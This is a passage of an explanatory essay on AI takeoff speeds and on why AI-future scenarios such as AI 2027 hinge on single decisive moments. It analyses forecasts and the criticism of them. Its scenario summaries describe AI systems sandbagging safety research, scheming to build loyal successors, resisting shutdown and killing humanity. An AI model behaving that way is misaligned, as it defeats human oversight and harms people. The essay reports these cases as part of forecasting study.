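# Single decisive moments and fast takeoff in AI scenarios

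## Scenarios, takeoff and turning points

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a committee of company and government representatives votes in October 2027 on whether the leading American AI company may keep using a system that the company's researchers suspect of working against them. If the committee votes 6–4 to continue, humans go extinct. If it votes 6–4 to slow down, a small group of people ends up in control of the future.

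Many of the best-known published stories about the future of AI follow roughly the same plot, in which one laboratory makes a breakthrough, events speed up, and a single choice settles the outcome. Writers on AI disagree about why. Some expect progress so fast that such a moment really would occur. Others expect progress in small steps, with many companies and governments involved, and some suspect that the climax comes from the needs of storytelling. The disagreement is hard to follow at first because people use the same words, especially "takeoff", for different things.

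### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, written for others to examine and not always meant as the most likely path. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, is a set of five contrasting futures that British officials can test policies against. The office states that they are not predictions and gives no likelihoods. To make the original 2023 set, staff picked five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as AI capability and geopolitics, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative, so the set is not an estimate of what will happen.

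A probability forecast gives a number for a defined event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047 in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Prediction markets pointed to the 2030s, according to the same review. Anyone can score such a forecast once the date has passed. But it doesn't describe how the world would get there, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a bare percentage about whether a given action would change it.

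Scenario writers have to decide what happens next at every step, which exposes gaps. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, describes drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The writers then noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to build it earlier in the plot, and changed their own policy priorities as well. However, scenarios leave out probabilities. The group remarks that it would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the government nationalises AI, so a scenario takes one path and leaves readers to guess which steps its writers feel sure of.

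Scenarios also differ in purpose. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, written for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, but called the result one of many possible futures. The group's later *AI 2040* is a recommendation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *One Extinction Scenario*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that their story of an AI named Sable "isn't a prediction".

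The date in a scenario's title is easy to misread, even when the scenario is meant to be accurate. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they forecast 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people). Their median dates, by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A forecaster might, for example, give 2027 a 15% chance and every later year less, so that the total doesn't reach 50% until the early 2030s.

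### The arithmetic of detailed stories

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The steps need not be independent, because each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account. With ten steps at 90% each, the chance is about 35%. With twenty steps at 80% each, it is about 1%, and a scenario the length of *AI 2027* has far more than twenty steps.

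The 11% path may still be the best guess. If each of the ten steps can go two ways, and the odds at each step don't depend on what came before, there are 1,024 possible paths and none is more likely than the one in the story. Each path that departs from the story at exactly one step has a 2.7% chance, but there are ten such paths, and together they have a 27% chance, two and a half times that of the story itself. The AI Futures Project accepts that its own best guess may not be very likely.

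Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, since many routes may lead to the same outcome. In the ten-step example, an ending that needs every step has an 11% chance, one that depends on a single step has an 80% chance, and one that happens however the steps go is certain. So multiplying the probabilities can't refute a scenario's conclusion unless we know how many of the steps the conclusion needs. In these terms, the claim that one vote settles everything means that the result would have been the same even if the other steps had gone differently.

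Readers do not naturally do this sum. People rate events they can easily imagine as more likely, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project warns that this affects scenario writers too. Brookings (2020), the Washington think tank, similarly warned that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, basing all later estimates of a risk on their first.

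### Four questions in one plot

Takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as people to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. The usual scenario combines assumptions about four separate questions: how long takeoff lasts, whether it happens in jumps, how many actors matter, and whether one event settles the outcome.

Researchers have no common scale for the length of a takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months to years, and slow if it took decades to centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic definition, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year,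 compared with about 3% today, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Sarma and colleagues note that the two definitions give different answers if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before companies deploy it, because the takeoff would then be fast by Bostrom's definition while the economy had hardly changed. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* opens with the complaint that people who argue about slow and fast takeoff often turn out to mean something quite different from what their listeners supposed.

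In discussing decisive moments, a takeoff of about a year or less counts as fast, because it leaves little time for a legislature to react or a rival to catch up. Bostrom's standard is much stricter, and the takeoff in *AI 2027*, which takes months, would count as moderate under it. People who expect a takeoff this fast usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. The rapid acceleration that would result is called an intelligence explosion.

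Whether a takeoff is continuous is a separate question from how fast it is. In a continuous takeoff, slightly weaker systems always come shortly before stronger ones. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, a fast takeoff can be continuous if the rapid progress follows a predictable pattern, and a slow one can be discontinuous if it contains surprising breakthroughs. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that smooth takeoffs would be faster on average, because developers could use each new system to help build the next. In a sharp takeoff, nobody would seriously apply AI to AI development until near the end. The post presents this view only tentatively, but the possibility is reason enough not to use "slow" to mean "smooth".

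A scenario can also include a jump without a fast takeoff. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes one in which AI progress has levelled off by 2027. In one ending of that scenario, the leading company's last large training run succeeds anyway and produces a sudden gain in reliability. No intelligence explosion follows, and a competitor has a comparable system four months later.

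A multipolar world has several comparably powerful actors, none of which can impose its will on the rest. The opposite case is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. A multipolar takeoff can be both fast and continuous. For example, if the best system's score on some measure of capability doubles every month for a year, it ends 4,096 times higher, so the takeoff is fast. It is also continuous, because each month's system scores only twice as high as the last. Two rivals that follow the same curve one month behind always have half the leader's score. Whether that is close enough to keep the leader from dominating depends on what the score measures, not on how fast or smoothly it rises.

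The last of the four questions needs the most careful wording. A turning point is an event that makes later development go differently than it otherwise would have. History has many of these. A decisive moment is a brief turning point that largely settles the final outcome. A critical juncture is a longer but still fairly short period in which choices are unusually open and have lasting effects, and it can pass without any single day being decisive. All three ideas assume some contingency, meaning that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. If every path leads to the same outcome, there can be dramatic events along the way but no decisive moment.

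A branch point is the place in a text where the story splits into alternative endings. It need not coincide with the point of no return, the time after which people can no longer change the outcome, whether or not anyone notices it pass. In *AI 2027* the two are about two months apart. The committee votes in October, and in the ending where it decides to carry on, the AI Futures Project gives December as the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

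A single choice can also determine the outcome without a fast takeoff. Rodriguez and Cox, in a video about *AI 2040*, describe a plot in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and then proceed cautiously for a decade. In this plot, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

### Three parts of the pattern

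The familiar plot has three parts, any of which can appear in a scenario without the others. The first is a technical breakthrough that speeds up progress, which in most versions is the automation of AI research. The second is a single laboratory so far ahead that its actions matter more than anyone else's. The third is a single decision, made by an identifiable person or body at an identifiable time, that determines the ending. An accident or a test result does not count as a decision, even if it has large consequences.

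The table below applies these tests to nine well-known scenarios. The Omega team scenario opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) is an essay by Christiano, and *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a much longer one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could gradually lose influence over society. The Centre for Future Generations scenarios come from *Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues. The rival-AIs scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (early 2026).

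| Scenario | One breakthrough | One laboratory | One decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega team (2017) | Yes | Yes | Partly: the choice to launch |
| *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) | No | No | No |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Yes | Partly: a national project | No |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | No | No | No |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sable story (2025) | Yes | Yes | No |
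| Centre for Future Generations set (2025) | In some | In some | Varies: in one, a training result divides the endings |
| Rival-AIs scenario (2026) | Yes | No | No |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | No | No | Yes |

Some of these marks are debatable. The crucial system in *AI 2027* comes at the end of a series of steadily stronger systems, and Sarma and colleagues think the scenario may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. Readers who think a breakthrough must be a sudden leap would change its "yes" for breakthrough to "no". The scenario's leading laboratory is also not far ahead. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine the others as 3–9 months behind, and the Chinese competitor has cut the gap to two months by the time of the vote. The scenario counts as having one laboratory because the vote concerns only that company's system.

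*AI 2027* is the scenario people most often have in mind when they discuss this pattern, but it is a poor guide to the others because it is the only one in the table with an unqualified "yes" in every column. *AI 2040* has only the single decision, and the Sable story has only the other two parts. The reasons writers put one laboratory at the centre may therefore not explain why they end on one choice.

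The rival-AIs scenario comes closest to a controlled comparison. It keeps the dates and fast takeoff of *AI 2027* but makes two main changes, along with a few smaller ones. Two American competitors trail the leader by only one month, and the suspect AI resists when officials move to shut it down. A merger, a presidential order, a leak, a drone strike and a treaty replace the single deciding vote, and none of them determines the ending on its own. The comparison reflects one author's judgement, not evidence about the world, and because the changes were made together, it does not show which of them removed the vote. It does show that someone can accept a fast takeoff and still write a story without a decisive committee meeting.

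The table covers widely circulated scenarios, not everything people have written. Rodriguez and Cox put the readership of *AI 2027* in the millions, and according to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance was among the readers. Few other scenarios have an audience of that size. The LessWrong post *60 possible futures* lists dozens of outcomes, including whole categories in which nobody builds AGI because people prevent it, and hardly any of them have become famous stories. If sharp choices help a story spread, a table of famous scenarios will make such choices look more common than they are among all the futures people have described.

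## The view that fast takeoff makes one moment decisive

The simplest explanation for the familiar plot is that its writers mean it literally. They expect that once AI can do AI research, it will improve so quickly that the people in charge will have time for only one or two real decisions before they lose control of events. The argument developed over about fifty years, well before anyone attached dates to it.

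### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good published the core of the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could start recursive self-improvement, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He added that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

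That proviso already implies a decisive moment, because people build the first such machine only once. But Good's reasoning doesn't establish whether the second machine would take a week or a century to design. *State of play of AI progress*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects that is partly about what might slow an intelligence explosion, grants that an explosion is the natural conclusion if one extrapolates from conditions inside today's laboratories.

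Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar design, yet people build cities and chimpanzees do not. Yudkowsky inferred that modest changes to a mind can greatly increase what it can do. He also argued that an AI that rewrites its own code would have a feedback loop that evolution lacked, because each improvement would make the AI a better designer, whereas cleverer animals did not improve natural selection.

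Yudkowsky also argued that such a loop would probably either fizzle out or run away. It would proceed at a pace that suits human institutions only if improvements got harder to make at almost exactly the rate the AI got better at making them, which would be a coincidence. He thought a single project could go through the whole process, since its AI could use each new insight immediately without waiting for the rest of the economy. Hanson instead expected improvements to come from many places and to spread.

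In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the speed of a system's improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. At first people supply the effort. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system becomes more capable. Capability then grows exponentially if the difficulty stays constant, and faster if the difficulty falls.

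The next step in the argument is to compare the length of takeoff with the gap between competitors, which in past technology races was usually a few months to a few years. Suppose the leading project is three months ahead. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes two months before the runner-up starts. If takeoff lasts ten years, the runner-up is never more than three months behind in a process that takes 120 months. So an ordinary lead can become a decisive strategic advantage simply because takeoff is short. In that case, whoever chooses the leading system's goals, or decides whether to keep running it, makes that choice for everyone.

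Tegmark's story of the Omega team illustrates this argument. A secretive group inside a large company builds Prometheus, an AI that specializes in programming AI systems, and one morning sets it to work on itself. Prometheus finishes its first redesign by 10 a.m. The fifth version, at 2 p.m., astonishes the team, and by nightfall the tenth is ready to start earning money. The team then builds a media empire, gains political influence, and finally controls a world government. These later stages take much longer than a day, but nobody outside the team understands what is happening in time to resist, so the only choice that matters is the one to launch. Tegmark assumes this speed without arguing for it, and a reader who doubts that a program could redesign itself in a morning has no reason to accept the rest.

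### What happens in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project tried to supply the missing reasons. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, and OpenBrain's AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5. OpenBrain concentrates on systems that speed up AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and in January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of that progress. China steals Agent-2 in February.

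In March 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which automates coding. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster than it would be without AI, because experiments still take time to run and people are still better at choosing them. By June it is ten times faster and most of the human researchers have nothing useful to add. OpenBrain releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, in July. Its American rivals realise they can't keep up and lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the President's support. By August progress is 25 times faster at OpenBrain and ten times faster at DeepCent, which is two months behind. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres, and Chinese overtures about arms control produce no agreement.

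Agent-4 follows in September. Each copy is a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed, so OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every week. Training has also given Agent-4 goals its makers did not intend, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers find some evidence of this, but no proof. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been holding back, and probes of its internal workings suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, while the company's leaders worry about the two-month lead. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds to the uproar by creating the Oversight Committee that takes the vote.

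If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. That month China, now three months behind and alarmed by its own researchers' evidence of misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses. By December Agent-5 is advising senior politicians and generals. The company releases it to the public in 2028, and both countries let AI run a huge build-up of robots and weapons. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange for a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, to replace them. It serves the two AIs, though the governments believe it will serve their people. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds people an obstacle to its expansion and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

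In the AI Futures Project's other ending, the Oversight Committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, and researchers question isolated copies until they contradict one another. The company then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. To restore OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain has an aligned system, Safer-2, by January 2028 and a superintelligent one, Safer-4, by April. In July, Safer-4 and DeepCent's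 system negotiate a treaty in which DeepCent's system secretly betrays the Chinese government. A bloodless coup topples the Chinese Communist Party around 2030, and countries join a world government that the United States effectively controls. The Oversight Committee may return its power to elected institutions or keep it indefinitely.

In this plot, speed raises the stakes of hesitation, since at 50 times the normal pace a one-month pause gives up about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. It also keeps the number of people who can decide very small. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that is otherwise unchanged, because AI companies would probably rather put their resources into the next system than release the current one. In that world, factories, courts and voters have had no time to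 react.

Even so, a vote to continue settles more than a vote to slow down. It is nearly final, although China's offer in November gives the President one more chance to stop. After a vote to slow down, people keep control only if the interrogations work, the researchers find a training method that produces the right goals, the rivals surrender their computing power and China refrains from war. If each of these had an independent 80% chance, people would keep control only about 41% of the time. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its assumptions about alignment in this ending are optimistic.

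### The arithmetic of a one-year takeoff

The scenario's dates were somewhat early even by its writers' own estimates. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating it as about the 80th percentile for speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate the length of the takeoff separately in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that coding is automated in March 2027 and use four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher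 at the company. The fourth is superintelligence, which has a similar lead over the best humans in every cognitive task.

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or more computing power. They then estimated how much faster AI would make the work at the beginning and at the end of the gap. Dividing the human time by each speed-up gives an upper and a lower limit on how long the gap would take.

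| Gap | Human researchers alone | Speed-up, start to end | Years at starting speed | Years at ending speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.38 | 0.05 |
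| Whole takeoff | 118 years | 5 to 2,000 times | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The actual time should fall between the two limits, because the AI improves along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the speed-up grows exponentially with the share of the work done. If people alone would need H years to cross a gap, and the speed-up rises from a to b, the gap takes H(1 − a/b)/(a ln(b/a)) years. The three gaps then take about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years, or a little over ten months in all. Their simulation also allows for uncertainty, including a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, and its median for the whole takeoff is about one year. The projected date for superintelligence is therefore April 2028. The scenario uses December 2027 because the team had fixed the plot before it finished adjusting the forecast.

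In the same formula, the decisive moment depends heavily on the human-only times. If they were ten times longer, at 40, 190 and 950 years, with the same speed-ups, takeoff would last about 8.6 years, with limits of 2.8 and 19. In *AI 2027* the committee votes between the second and third milestones, which are about three and a half months apart by the formula. DeepCent's two-month lag is more than half of that gap. If the gap were three years, the same lag would be about a twentieth of it, and OpenBrain could stop using Agent-4 for two months and lose very little. The committee could wait for better evidence and vote again, Congress could legislate, and a treaty negotiation could fail and restart. Letting a misaligned system design its successor might still be irreversible, but people would have years to find out whether they were about to do it.

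A tenfold error is well within the uncertainty that Kokotajlo and Lifland report. Their 80% range for the second gap is 2.3 to 380 human-only years, and for the third it is 2.4 to 1,000,000. Only the first gap has a fairly narrow range, 1.5 to 10 years when it isn't zero. The resulting 80% range for the date of superintelligence begins in June 2027 and ends after 2100. Professional forecasters they consulted from the company FutureSearch expected the first gap to take 0.55 years and the second to take a year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years for each.

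### Where the inputs come from

The four-year figure for the first gap is a weighted guess over several cases. The coder may need new training exercises to become a good researcher, which would take people about two years to build. Or the missing skill may need much more computing power or a new scientific idea, which would take about five years.

The figure of 19 years is an extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that humanity will have done the equivalent of about ten years of AI research, at the 2025 rate, when AI matches the median researcher at a leading company, and that people would need another five years to build AI that matches the best one. That step multiplies the total by 1.5. Going twice as far again means multiplying by 1.5 twice more, which takes the total from 15 to about 34 years and adds 19. If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the factor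 would be 2 and the same rule would give 60 years. A similar extrapolation produces the 95 years for the last gap.

The speed-ups rest on equally thin evidence. For the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods. Multiplying separate estimates for every way AI could help gave a speed-up of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The other two methods drew on small surveys of researchers and gave 26 and 24, so they used 25. The next figure, 250, depends on eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The friends estimated how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best, and attributed a factor of about 3.25 to better choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland squared this to get roughly ten, then multiplied it by 25. In December 2025 they added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on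 intuitive judgment", which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

The most common objection is that automating one part of research leaves the others as bottlenecks. If waiting for experiments takes half of a researcher's time, infinitely fast coding can at most double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that a better researcher chooses more informative experiments and so needs fewer. The size of the speed-up then depends on how far AI can surpass people at choosing experiments, a skill that AI researchers call research taste. Nobody has observed taste above the human range, and the forecast assumes that AI can go far beyond it.

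### Criticism of the original model

The March 2027 starting date came from a separate model of when AI would automate coding, and that model drew the most detailed criticism. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who had worked through the code objected to the model's structure and its numbers. One version of the model extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In the faster of two growth curves, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

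Infinitely many such doublings fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years whatever its starting value. Even if AI in 2025 had been able to complete only tasks that take a person a nanosecond, this curve would have produced a superhuman coder before 2030. The critic accepted that the curve might be a rough approximation for a short period, but found little evidence for choosing it. The original code also treated the 10% as certain, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. One of the supporting arguments, about shrinking delays between training and release, implied slower growth if it was valid at all.

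Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He accepted some of its points and agreed to withdraw the argument about release delays, but still disagreed about method. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project announced revisions that pushed back its median date for the superhuman coder by a year and a half, but it kept the idea of a time horizon that becomes infinite. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the trend must reach infinity at some date.

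The December post also discloses mistakes in the old model, which implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. Correcting these and other things moved the median date for full coding automation about three to five years later. The delay does not refute the idea of a decisive moment, since a one-year takeoff that begins in 2032 leaves as little time for decisions as one that begins in 2027. But how quickly improvements get harder to find also matters for the takeoff itself.

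### When progress feeds on itself

Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be* (2025) studies what happens after AI can do all AI research. In their model, whether progress accelerates depends on r, which is roughly how many times software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. r is lower if good ideas quickly become scarce or if researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, so it takes 71% as long with r = 2 and twice as long with r = 0.5.

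In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first took three months, any number of doublings would fit within ten months, until the software approached its physical limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's best guess for r fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by 2025, which means that each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. They also discuss the contrary view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch, who think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need to run experiments. On that view, an intelligence explosion would stop before making software ten times more efficient. Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), take the limits on experiments seriously but see plausible ways around them. For example, algorithmic improvements have historically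 made experiments more efficient.

The December 2025 model replaced r with an estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project asks what would happen after full automation if only taste kept improving, while computing power and coding ability stayed fixed. Better software improves the AI's taste, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which has the same effect as adding research effort. But each further software improvement takes more effort to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if each tenfold gain in software adds more research effort than the next one requires.

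With the median settings, each tenfold gain in software takes about 17% longer than the last, because each gain multiplies research effort by about 1.8 while the next one needs about 2.1 times as much effort. The AI Futures Project counts doublings of research speed instead, and by that measure each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. But the uncertainty is large. In 38% of the simulations the doublings become faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the forecast behind *AI 2027*.

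These results also bear on Yudkowsky's claim that a feedback loop would almost certainly fizzle out or run away. The old forecast behaved somewhat like that, but the new one gives less probability to very fast and very slow takeoffs because it includes growth in computing power, which keeps progress going even where the loop alone would fade. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. Lifland's own estimates, which also account for factors outside the model such as AI-designed hardware, were 30% and 60%. So in December 2025 one of the main forecasters behind *AI 2027* thought a takeoff short enough to force a single decision was a serious possibility, but less likely than not.

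Kokotajlo stayed closer to the original story and expected much the same events to take a year or two longer, though with no company as far ahead as OpenBrain. Kokotajlo also trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of automation, and expected little new evidence about takeoff during 2026, although evaluators did begin that year to measure how much AI was accelerating AI research. In the simulations, an early start tends to come with a fast takeoff. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a stronger feedback loop than the original forecast, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo was not sure that this link is real. If automation comes later, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

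## The view that progress is continuous and has no single moment

The argument for a decisive moment depends on one project racing ahead of the rest of the economy. Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky in 2008 was that this hardly ever happens.

### Many small gains

Hanson argued that famous inventions account for a fairly small part of economic growth. Most of it comes from a huge number of minor improvements, each useful in some narrow setting, which many firms make and then sell to or copy from one another. A project that tried to outgrow the world by improving itself would have to match the combined progress of all those firms. Hanson expected machine intelligence to improve the same way, as a growing stock of specialised knowledge and tools, with many companies trading the parts.

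Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses its own tools to make better tools, and asked whether an investor should believe its plan to outgrow the world economy. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California tried something similar in the 1960s, building the computer mouse and early hypertext so that its staff could use them to develop further tools. The inventions eventually spread through the whole computer industry, but the laboratory never gained a runaway lead. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's process still depended on human brains, which did not change. The example is therefore evidence against runaway growth from better tools, but it doesn't show what happens once the tools do the designing.

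Hanson expected a turbulent future. In an essay the same year, he estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 280 times with farming and 60 times with industry. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson still thought no single project would control this growth, because earlier leaders had gained a great deal without gaining control of everyone else.

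Some of Hanson's argument looks less accurate now. A handful of companies train the leading AI models, and they use one general method where he expected a collection of specialised tools. But the models learned mostly from text that millions of people wrote, which fits his emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

### Slightly worse versions

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that weaker AI systems will already have changed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrive. He reasons that many people are trying to build powerful AI, and it is nearly always easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore have the slightly worse AI first. If an AI could transform the world, a slightly worse one would give its owners almost as much economic growth and military strength.

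Christiano expected AI that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year to come years before AI that could make it grow by 100%. His dispute with Yudkowsky was therefore about the period before superintelligence. Christiano also places the disagreement there in a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, where he admits that he doesn't really understand the other side's view.

The obvious objection to this view is Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees, whose minds are only slightly worse than human minds but who have nothing close to human civilisation. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or making technology, so they show how little use a mind can be when it has not been selected to be useful. AI companies push their systems to be more useful at every stage, so they should find gains in usefulness early.

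The same reasoning applies to recursive self-improvement, since AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how this might happen. Early coding assistants speed up AI research a little, later systems speed it up more, and systems near human level do most of the research. Each stage takes less time than a simple extrapolation would suggest, and the last stages take much less. The alternative is that a single key insight takes AI directly from far below human level to human level or beyond. Christiano did not rule this out, and gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance.

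### What the growth test measures

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires four years of growth averaging 19% before the first year of 100% growth. The table shows two hypothetical paths, both starting with several years of 3% growth. The growth rate then doubles every year on the slower path and quadruples every year on the faster one.

| Year | Slower path: growth that year | Slower path: growth over four years | Faster path: growth that year | Faster path: growth over four years |
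|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| 2 | 6% | 16% | 12% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 26% | 48% | 76% |
| 4 | 24% | 52% | 192% | 399% |
| 5 | 48% | 118% | | |
| 6 | 96% | 303% | | |
| 7 | 192% | 950% | | |

Counting in calendar years, the slower path passes the test. Output has doubled over four years by the end of year 5, and the first single year that doubles it is year 7. The faster path fails, because output grows only 76% in the four years before a single year nearly triples it. Yet neither path contains a jump, because on each path the growth rate rises by the same factor every year. The test measures how quickly growth accelerates, while the argument about slightly worse versions only shows that it accelerates smoothly. To conclude that the test will be passed, Christiano also needs each step to take a fairly long time.

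AI Impacts, a research group, asks whether a takeoff that failed the test would have any precedent. The Industrial Revolution passes a version of the test with longer doubling times. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, world output doubled over the roughly sixty years to around 1880, and it did not double within fifteen years until after the Second World War, more than sixty years later.

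Economic output may also be a poor measure of AI progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI could improve gradually and barely affect the economy until just before it became transformative, because the AI-driven part of the economy starts small. If that part begins at 1% of output and doubles every year while everything else grows 3%, total growth is 4.0% in the first year and 4.9% in the second. Growth is still below 10% in the fourth year, though the AI part has grown sixteenfold by the end of it.

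Bottlenecks also hide steady progress. If AI does a share *s* of some work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the work gets done 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Someone who watched only the output would see little change for years and then a surge, even though the automated share had risen steadily.

### Adoption sets the pace

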